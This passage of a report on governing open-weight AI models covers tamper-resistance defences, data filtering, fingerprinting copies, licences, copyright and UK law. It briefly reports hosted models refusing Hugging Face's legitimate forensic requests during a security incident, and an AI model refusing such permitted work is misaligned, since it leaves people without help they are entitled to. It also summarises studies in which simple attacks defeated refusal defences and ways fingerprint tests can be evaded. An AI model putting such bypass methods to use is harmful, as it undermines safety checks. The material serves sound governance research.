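An attacker may not need fine-tuning to bypass these defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against simple, well-known methods that require no further training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from generally below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, with TAR holding up better than SEAM. The defences had protected the models' refusals against fine-tuning but left the underlying knowledge intact. Unlearning is supposed to remove that knowledge,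 but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that nobody can yet certify that any method in use removes the knowledge rather than just hiding it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the choice of training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open models. The institute helped produce the 2025 filtering study, so it is not neutral. The 2026 evaluations mostly support its preference for filtering over defences added after training, although TamperBench did not test filtering. Filtering now seems to slow modification somewhat and make it require good data, while the later defences do little to stop anyone determined.

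### Skills that defenders also need

Biology is a fairly convenient subject for filtering, because most people never ask a model how to modify a virus. Even there, filtering damages neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine made their models slightly worse at biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a narrow filter, which removes only biology articles, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The strict filter is less likely to leave useful fragments behind, but it discards a large part of science.

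Filtering is much harder for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. Someone repairing a program has to recognise the flaw and often understand how an intruder would exploit it. *CyberDualEval* (2026) points out that help diagnosing a weakness can also help an attacker use it. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for filtering.

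The security company F5 describes how Hugging Face needed an open model while investigating a security incident, because the hosted models it tried first refused its legitimate forensic requests. It ran the open model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the incident data private. If GLM's developer had thoroughly filtered out knowledge of attacks, the model might have accepted the requests but lacked the knowledge to fulfil them. A security team could restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, as an attacker could, but it would have to do so before an emergency.

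Some developers are trying to build such models anyway. The discussion under O'Brien's post mentions a Reuters report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, had curbed the hacking ability of a new model. One participant thought the results on Moonshot's private tests looked weak.

A developer can use the same filter on subjects that are not dangerous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model. If the filtered data are public, other developers may train on them without knowing what is missing. The durability that makes filtering attractive for removing weapons knowledge would also make this censorship harder to undo.

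Putting the sensitive knowledge in a removable part of the model may avoid the trade-off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Training text on each subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared weights only about half the time. Deleting a module removed most of the model's knowledge of the subject, about as effectively as filtering the training data. The method needed one training run to produce a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering.

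The cybersecurity result offers limited reassurance. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of research papers, not whether it could break into or secure a computer. Ordinary program code remained in the shared training data, and a model that understands code well may find flaws in it without having read about hacking. The researchers also allowed only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning when testing whether the knowledge would come back.

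A developer could publish the weights without the cybersecurity module and offer the complete model to approved defenders as a hosted service. Defenders would then depend on the developer to approve them and answer their requests, and would have to send it their incident data.

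## Identifying a model as a copy of another

Developers can do little to stop people modifying open models, so enforcement mostly deals with copies that already exist, which investigators first have to recognise. Suppose the uncensored Plover turns up on Hugging Face as "Sandpiper-8B", with a description that doesn't mention Plover. An investigator could compare the file with known files, read what the uploader declared, compare the weights, or ask the model questions and study its answers.

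Most of this work concerns whether one model is derived from another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived if it reuses the other's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code.

### Hashes and declared ancestry

The check that takes the least compute uses hashes, the short codes that the LibreAGI paper used to match its catalogue to Hugging Face. A host computes the hash of each upload and looks it up in a list of hashes of banned files. A match practically proves that the files are identical. But changing even one of Plover's 8 billion weights produces a completely different hash, so this check finds only exact copies. Compressing the model or saving the same weights in another number format also defeats it. Most uncensored repositories hold repackaged copies, which a list built from the originals would miss. The host would have to find each copy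 some other way before adding its hash to the list.

Hugging Face also lets uploaders name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60 per cent of models on the site declare no parent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even among the 500 most downloaded models, 498 of which had a description, the descriptions rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped the model.

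A missing declaration is weak evidence of bad faith when most uploaders leave the field blank, although some licences require a fork to name the original. Uploaders can also falsely claim a well-known parent to attract users. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) treats rejecting such claims as a separate task. The Welsh technician would probably name Plover correctly, but the stranger has a reason not to if he expects the host to remove his fork. The field is therefore least reliable for the forks that enforcement is meant to catch.

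### Comparing weights

A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that shows which model it descends from. Weights make good fingerprints because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Two models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with very different weights, even if their developers used the same data.

One simple measure treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes their cosine similarity:

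$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Two models can be compared by treating their weights as lists of numbers and calculating a similarity score, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates this score from a sample of the weights. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

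modelDNA combines this measure with three others. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose publishers had documented their parentage, and it picked the right parent for all 13 that they scored. It also made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. They set aside two awkward cases. In one of these, SOLAR-10.7B, the developers had added layers to an existing model, and the tool reported no match.

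*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject, is that two models began from independent random weights. A model's internal units have no natural order, but the random starting weights fix an arbitrary one, which fine-tuning preserves. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, but if one descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. It is therefore possible to calculate exactly how often chance would produce such an orderly pairing.

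Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. Rearranging a model's weights can defeat this test without changing what the model does. They built a second test that tolerates rearrangement and differences in architecture, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee.

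Comparison can also recover the proportions in which models were merged. Because merging averages the parents' weights, a sample from the merged model is roughly the same average of samples from the parents, and software can solve for the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, modelDNA's estimates were within 0.011 of each. However, the investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

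Related models can be too similar to tell apart, which is a more awkward problem for enforcement. One fine-tune of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and modelDNA misclassified it as the same model saved in another format. Rounding weights to 4 bits introduces an error about as large as the effect of light fine-tuning. A comparison might therefore prove that Sandpiper descends from Plover without showing whether it is an ordinary compressed copy or the uncensored one. The host would have to ask it some harmful questions to find out.

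Comparing weights also requires the weight file, which a hosted service does not provide. The comparison cannot detect distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests a weight comparison on small models, therefore counts distilled models as unrelated to the models they learned from.

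### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, which means that only part of the model is used for each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from its competitor Alibaba. To do this, Huawei would have had to convert Qwen2.5-14B into a larger mixture of experts, a technique called upcycling, and then train it further.

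*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examines four matrices in each layer that control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. The researchers computed each matrix's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread, and plotted the values layer by layer to get four curves for each model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

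Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on models known to be related. Alibaba had openly upcycled one of its own small models, and the curves of the original and upcycled models remained very similar. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, the GitHub post also cited as evidence a copyright notice naming the Qwen team and Alibaba that was still in Huawei's released code.

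Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes it as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also described it as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

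The copyright notice is poor evidence about the weights, because a company can reuse another's code and still train its own model. The correlation of 0.927 is stronger evidence, but the curves it compares have only one value per layer and leave out nearly everything about the weights. Correlations between different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is less of an outlier than the comparison with unrelated models suggests. The paper is also careless in places. For example, it gives Huawei's stated amount of training text for Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. Zhu and colleagues' test for models with different architectures would have been a stronger check.

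The dispute settled very little. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir complained that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis during the dispute. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of fingerprinting, mentions several studies suggesting that a "famous" mixture-of-experts model came from Qwen2.5, so HonestAGI may not be alone in its conclusion. But Huawei's denial stands, and none of these accounts reports a ruling or an agreed independent test.

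Even proof that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen might not have shown that Huawei broke a licence. Chae and colleagues note that most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies build on them. A finding that Huawei had misdescribed how it made its model would have been more damaging.

### Testing outputs

If a company offers Sandpiper only as a hosted service, an investigator can send it requests but cannot download it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The test relies on a fine-tuned model still making many of the same word choices as its parent.

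The investigator writes a few thousand short, random prompts that have no obvious continuation. ("To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".) She gives each prompt to Sandpiper and to Plover, and records whether they produce the same next token. The test statistic is based on the share of the $T$ prompts on which they agree:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with the same next token}}{T}$$

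Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so this share means little by itself. She therefore measures how often Sandpiper agrees with each of several control models that are certainly not its ancestors, giving shares $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and so on. For each control, the null hypothesis is that Sandpiper agrees with Plover no more than with that control, or $\mu \le \mu_i$. A standard test for comparing two proportions uses

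$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the two shares. Suppose that Sandpiper agrees with Plover on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900. Then $\mu$ is 0.4, $\mu_i$ is 0.3 and $z$ is about 8. Anything above 1.64 would be significant at the 5 per cent level for a single comparison. She concludes that Sandpiper derives from Plover only if it passes against every control, after a correction for making several comparisons at once.

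Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships (its recall). These trials involved picking the parent from a list. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent.

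The 5 per cent level limits only the errors that come from the chance selection of prompts, so it is not the share of accusations that are false. Two medical models trained separately on similar texts may really agree more with each other than with any control, and adding prompts only makes that agreement more statistically significant. Precision fell slightly as the researchers added prompts. It also depended heavily on the controls. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision dropped to 55 per cent on one set of models and below 10 per cent on a more varied set.

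*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer method that shuffles the scores among the candidate models to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The method still depends on outputs, which can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, even though CodeLlama is Llama 2 with extensive further training and Meta trained the original Llama separately. A hosted service can also change the answers by adding hidden instructions or filters. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test.

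### Fingerprints planted by the developer

The traits described so far arise without any effort by the developer, so an investigator can look for them in models that are already public. A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release. For example, Plover's developer might train it to answer "What does the heron keep under the bridge?" with "Eleven brass buttons". If Sandpiper gives the same answer, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The developer can check this with a single request.

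Researchers use inconsistent names for the features that identify a copied model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls planted marks "watermarks" and reserves "fingerprint" for traits that arise by themselves, but many of the papers it surveys call both fingerprints. It treats a match on natural traits as probabilistic evidence, whereas a planted mark lets the developer check for a secret that it chose in advance. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes using planted fingerprints to enforce licences on models that people run on their own machines, with financial penalties for unlicensed use.

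A planted fingerprint cannot help identify copies of a model that was released without one. Permitted and banned forks both inherit the fingerprint, so its presence does not show that a fork is banned.

Compression does little damage to most fingerprints of either kind, but fine-tuning does more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based methods became clearly weaker on some extensively fine-tuned models, while its own method was hardly affected. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its planted fingerprints survived compression and later fine-tuning, but *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased one earlier type of planted fingerprint and made another unreliable.

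Merging tends to dilute a planted fingerprint. In *FPEdit* (2025), the mark faded as the researchers mixed in more of a model that lacked it, but KinGuard's mark survived merging almost intact. The favourable results mostly come from the people who invented the methods. The same was true of the defences against tampering, which did worse when others tested them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite work from 2025 in which deliberate attacks defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

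### When banned forks are rare

Checking one suspicious model is much easier than scanning a whole site. Suppose a site has 3 million repositories, of which 12,000 are banned forks. A detector catches 95 per cent of the banned forks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It correctly flags 11,400 repositories and misses 600. But 1 per cent of the other 2,988,000 is 29,880, so the total is 41,280 flags, and the share that are right is

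$$\frac{11{,}400}{11{,}400 + 29{,}880} \approx 28\%$$

If the site removed everything the detector flagged, nearly three-quarters of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. Having employees spend ten minutes checking each flag instead would take about 6,900 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers usually test on sets in which derived models are common. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two sets, 383 of the 531 models were derived. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method for planting a mark that passes from a model to others trained on its outputs. Its tests used 100 positive and 100 negative trials, and the paper acknowledges that real proportions may differ.

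In *AttnDiff* (2026), a detector at one setting found all 36 derivatives of a Llama model but also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models, so 82 per cent of its flags were correct. At the same error rates on the hypothetical site, fewer than 2 per cent of flags would be correct, because derivatives would make up a much smaller share of the models. A stricter setting would produce fewer false flags but could miss some derivatives.

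Even modelDNA's record of no false matches in 107 pairs is too short to establish how often it makes them. A tool with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves describe the result as "no errors at this scale". They set the tool to abstain in doubtful cases because they regard a false accusation as worse than a missed copy.

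A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the site runs another detector with the same error rates on the 41,280 flagged repositories, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. About 10,830 banned forks and 299 other models would remain flagged, so 97 per cent of the flags would be right. Two detectors that both compare weights would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Combining a weight comparison with a test of behaviour seems more promising.

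An ancestry test also differs from the detector in the example because it flags every fork of a model, whether or not the fork is banned. If Plover has 5,000 forks on the site and 50 of them break a rule, a perfect ancestry test flags all 5,000. Many models have licences that explicitly allow derivatives. Chae and colleagues found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the 500 most downloaded models. A fork of Plover can also be harmless, like the technician's model, which summarises medical notes. To act against a fork, the developer or host still has to show which rule it breaks.

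## Licences, copyright and contract as grounds for enforcement

Suppose an ancestry test has shown that "Sandpiper-8B" descends from Plover. To get it taken down, or to stop somebody using it, Plover's developer still has to show that the person broke a rule. Developers write one such rule themselves, the licence, which sets out what people may do with the published weights. It is doubtful whether a court would enforce a licence against most people who end up with a copy.

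### Kinds of licence

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, alter, sell and redistribute a model, as long as copies include the licence text and certain notices. If Plover had such a licence, the stranger who removed its refusals could breach it only by omitting that text or those notices.

Community licences allow most uses but put conditions on commercial ones. The Llama 3.1 licence, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), requires users to follow naming rules and very large platforms to get separate permission. Moonshot's licences for its Kimi models have become stricter. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, compares two of them. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3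 also covers companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Other licences restrict what people do with a model, whoever they are. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licences). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) identified 22 kinds of clause in licences with use restrictions, and almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. A licence like this might forbid using Plover for fraud without forbidding anyone to remove its refusals.

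Most models have no such restrictions to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face and conventional open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. Some developers use an open-source licence but publish restrictions separately. Alibaba, for example, releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also publishes a usage policy, which the models' descriptions and licences do not mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights rules out such extra restrictions.

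### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose Plover's licence excludes companies with more than 100 million users, prohibits fraud, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same terms. People must click "I accept" before downloading Plover from the developer's page.

1. The Welsh technician clicks, fine-tunes Plover and uploads the result with a copy of the licence. Her page has no "I accept" button.
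2. A repackager compresses her model, uploads the smaller file without the licence, and picks "Apache 2.0" from the site's menu.
3. A messaging company with 200 million users finds the compressed file, reads the label and builds the model into its app.

The company did what the licence prohibits, but it never saw the licence. If copyright protects Plover's weights, the developer still has a good claim against the company, because the repackager could not give away rights he never had. If copyright does not protect them, the developer's only clear contract is with the technician, who complied with it.

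### Whether copyright protects weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that US copyright probably does not cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over the work. Plover's developer chose the data and the training method, but software, not a person, set the value of each of the 8 billion weights. US copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

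Licensors can answer that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. US courts have protected object code since the 1980s, although people rarely write or read it directly, and someone who downloads Plover copies every number exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that the analogy fails on authorship, because object code is mechanically translated from a program that a person wrote, and weights have no equivalent human-written source.

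The developer could instead argue that the model is a compilation of its training data. But AI companies don't own most of that data, and arguing that a model contains it would help the authors and publishers who are suing them for copying. Developers probably own copyright in the software they release alongside a model, but other software can run the same weights, as Ollama does with the 4-gigabyte Plover.

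Even Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which publishes a licence for models, doubts that copyright protects weights. He says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a file of weights is "basically data". Chae and colleagues also think copyright protection is unlikely, but point out that there is no settled precedent. Even if courts ruled that weights are protected, an adapter shared on its own contains none of Plover's weights, so the developer would still have to persuade a court that it was a derivative work.

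### Whether a contract binds later users

Copyright applies to everyone, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley note that the official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, require a click, but that people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of these copies may never have agreed to the original terms.

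Courts have sometimes held that software terms bind later users. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for model weights, because there may be no property for the terms to attach to. The developer also cannot easily blame whoever passed the model on, since an open-weight licence is meant to let people share the model.

If the stranger who removed Plover's refusals downloaded the original from the official page, he is in a weaker legal position than the messaging company, because he clicked "I accept". The developer's main difficulty would be identifying him.

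### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A contract that somebody did accept can still be unenforceable in the United States. Contract law there is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Pre-emption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left facts and ideas free to copy, and companies could undo that choice if their standard terms could prohibit copying them.

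Appeal courts disagree about how far contracts can restrict copying and use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced a ban on commercial use in a licence packaged with a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, unlike a right against the whole world, and many courts have followed it. Another ruled the opposite way in 2022, after the lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms of use claimed a power over copying that belongs to copyright law. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company collecting and selling users' public posts, writing that X was trying to create its own "private copyright system".

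The outcome for Plover would probably depend on the clause. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce bans on building competing models, because these come closest to controlling copying. A ban on commercial use has a better chance, since courts may treat it like a demand for payment. Clauses against impersonation or malicious code have the best chance, because they address harms that copyright law does not.

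A developer would therefore have its strongest case against a company that clicked to accept the terms, in a court that follows *ProCD*, over a specific harmful use. It could add the object-code argument in case the judge was sympathetic. Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow clauses of this kind may survive, and think enforcing them could be desirable. This counters the claim that model licences are worthless, but it helps only against people who dealt directly with the developer.

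### What the developer could win

Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss. A developer that gives Plover away would struggle to quantify its loss from the stranger's changes.

Copyright offers better remedies than contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeal court treated the conditions of a free software licence as enforceable through copyright, which makes it easier to get a court order to stop a violation. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, also cite a 2024 French appeal ruling that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching an open-source licence. Both cases concerned human-written software, so they help a model developer only if copyright protects weights too.

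The usual cheap remedy, a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), depends on a claim of copyright too. The Act also prohibits breaking digital locks, but the Copyright Office does not consider bypassing a model's guardrails or removing them by fine-tuning to be a breach. Henderson and Lemley think anti-hacking law is equally unpromising, because someone who alters a model already has permission to access all of it. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms. Some had suspended users' accounts, but that does not stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

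### A proposal to rewrite the Apache licence

Chae and colleagues published a draft revision of Apache 2.0 for models in 2026. The draft replaces the word "Work" with "Model" and makes clear that fine-tunes and merges count as derivatives. It licenses "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. Anyone who distributes a derivative must state in its model card (the description on its page) that they changed the model, and begin the derivative's name with the original model's name. The draft also attaches Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, and lets the licensor end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it.

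This would fix the conflict between a permissive licence and a separate usage policy. The naming rule would also help investigators when uploaders obey it. But a licence can grant only rights that the licensor has, and adding "other rights" to the wording doesn't create any. The messaging company still would not have agreed to the terms. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult and suggest supplementing the licence with acceptance screens at download and penalties imposed by hosting sites.

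The draft also needs editing because it keeps Apache's definition of the licence as sections 1 to 9 but puts the acceptable use policy in section 10. A defendant could argue that the policy is not part of the licence.

The Linux Foundation has taken the opposite approach with OpenMDW 1.1, released in May 2026. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so users need not worry about which apply to weights, and it imposes few obligations. TechTarget reports that Nvidia has adopted it. The doubts about copyright matter much less for a permissive licence, because its main purpose is to reassure users that the developer won't sue them.

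### How often people keep to licences

Restrictions tend to disappear as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, examined cases where a model's licence differed from its parent's. The licences mostly changed from commercial or restrictive ones, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive or "copyleft" ones (copyleft licences require derivatives to stay open). The study ranked licences in an order that 84 per cent of the changes followed. Far fewer models would have looser terms than their parents if developers' terms were passing down as intended.

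Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected data on 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, and found 136,375 GitHub repositories that used at least one of 9,112 popular models. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5 per cent conflicted with the model's licence. Of the applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence (the study's category for licences such as RAIL and Llama's), only 0.4 per cent had a licence of that type themselves.

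The one-third conflict rate depends on the researchers' rule that an application must include the original terms of a machine-learning licence, even if its own code has a different licence. Under two older sets of rules, the same links had conflict rates of 1.1 and 3.2 per cent. Under the researchers' rule, 84.9 per cent of the conflicts involved a model with a machine-learning licence inside a permissively licensed application, and without these the rate would be about 5 per cent. The one-third rate does not mean that a third of the programmers misused a model, because many of these applications presumably contain only an instruction to download the weights, and a programmer who puts an MIT licence on her own code has not necessarily tried to relicense Llama.

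In a 2026 study, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether the required documents were there. Of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 major organisations had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications using models that had both, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice.

Some of those applications may not have needed to, since the duty generally arises when someone redistributes a model. Repackagers do redistribute models, but they cannot pass on a licence file that the original developer never included. Strictly enforcing licence-file requirements would catch many harmless uploaders, and a malicious uploader could comply by adding a text file.

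### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried using takedown notices against leaked weights in 2023. That February it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the forum 4chan that let people copy the weights directly from one another's computers.

Meta sent DMCA notices to sites that hosted the LLaMA weights or helped people get them. GitHub took down llama-dl, a script that downloaded them. Shawn Presser, who wrote the script, publicly disputed that weights could be copyrighted, but the dispute never went before a judge. The notices made LLaMA harder to find on mainstream sites, but they could not affect the torrent, and copies continued to circulate.

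Some researchers took the licence seriously even though the weights were easy to get. The university team behind Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, initially published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so the team did not redistribute LLaMA itself. Users had to obtain the original weights separately and add the differences to them, which worked just as well with a leaked copy.

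Meta made the leak much less important in July 2023 by releasing Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. Formal complaints about models were still rare then. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face's public record of takedown requests from governments and companies listed only 10 by November.

### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor's maker launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's internet traffic and finding "kimi-k2p5" in the model's identifier. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and one of its founders said that not disclosing it had been a mistake. According to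 Cursor, about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

Kimi K2.5 had the same display clause as K2, as a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News shows. Cursor was taking in $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, according to the newsletter Natural 20. That is more than eight times the threshold, so under the public licence its product should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently.

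Moonshot congratulated Cursor and did not accuse it of anything. It said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosted service, under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the public licence or waived the display clause, but Moonshot did not say whether it did in the statement Willison reproduces. VentureBeat thinks Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. The public evidence shows an undisclosed base model but doesn't establish a breach.

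Cursor promised to name the base model next time. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it has since started training models from scratch, so it may soon no longer be subject to the Kimi licence.

### Why companies comply more readily than anonymous users

Cursor had strong reasons to settle the matter quickly, whether or not a court would have enforced the clause. It had a valuable reputation and business customers who wanted to know where its model came from. It also depended on Fireworks to run the model and might have wanted Moonshot's next one. Displaying a name on screen would probably have cost it less than even a small risk of losing a lawsuit.

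None of this applies to the stranger who uploads the uncensored Plover under a false name, because he has no customers to lose and needs nothing more from Plover's developer. If a host closes his account, he can open another. The developer might spend a large sum identifying him and win an order against someone who could not pay damages, while other people went on sharing the file.

Moonshot's newer licence is aimed at companies that Moonshot can find. A business that sells access to Kimi K3 needs to advertise it, and Willison counted seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out. Moonshot can check such a list and ask each company whether it has an agreement, but it has no comparable way to find out who is running a private copy.

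Smaller businesses can be as hard to reach as individuals, and some of the websites Lin and colleagues examined ran uncensored models whose licences prohibited commercial use.

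## Laws that prohibit particular models or modifications

A criminal law applies to everyone within a country's jurisdiction, whereas a private licence mostly binds people who accepted it. But legislators have to define what they are banning, and the definition determines which forks the law covers. Some legislators have based it on what a model is for, and others on how much someone has changed the model. Definitions based on the model's country of origin have so far appeared mostly in proposals.

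### Models made for child sexual abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the clearest ban on a kind of model. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems to cover a file of weights with no software attached. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

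Suppose a company releases Lapwing, an open-weight model that generates images from descriptions. A man trains an adapter for it on abuse images and posts the adapter online. Under section 72, he would commit an offence by making, keeping or sharing the adapter, as would anyone who knowingly downloaded it. The company would probably not be liable, because it made Lapwing for general use.

A fork of Lapwing that only removes its safety filter is harder to classify. Its maker could say he wanted to generate ordinary nudes, while a prosecutor could reply that removing the filter adapted the model for "facilitating" abuse images. The Act doesn't settle the question, which hasn't yet come before a court.

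Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator can argue in their defence that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, but someone accused of making one cannot. This defence would help a repackager who converts thousands of files automatically, at least until somebody complains. A person who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting site commits no offence by storing a user's file unless it learns what the file is and fails to remove it promptly. The section therefore gives sites a reason to act on complaints but not to search for generators.

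The offence also covers British people and companies acting abroad. A foreigner who uploads the adapter from another country is mostly beyond its reach.

Section 72 takes effect only when ministers make regulations to start it. The first regulations brought other parts of the Act into force on 29 June 2026 but not this section, and as of 25 August the official text still showed no start date for it. Until it takes effect, prosecutors have to rely on older laws against the images themselves.

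### Tools that undress people in photographs

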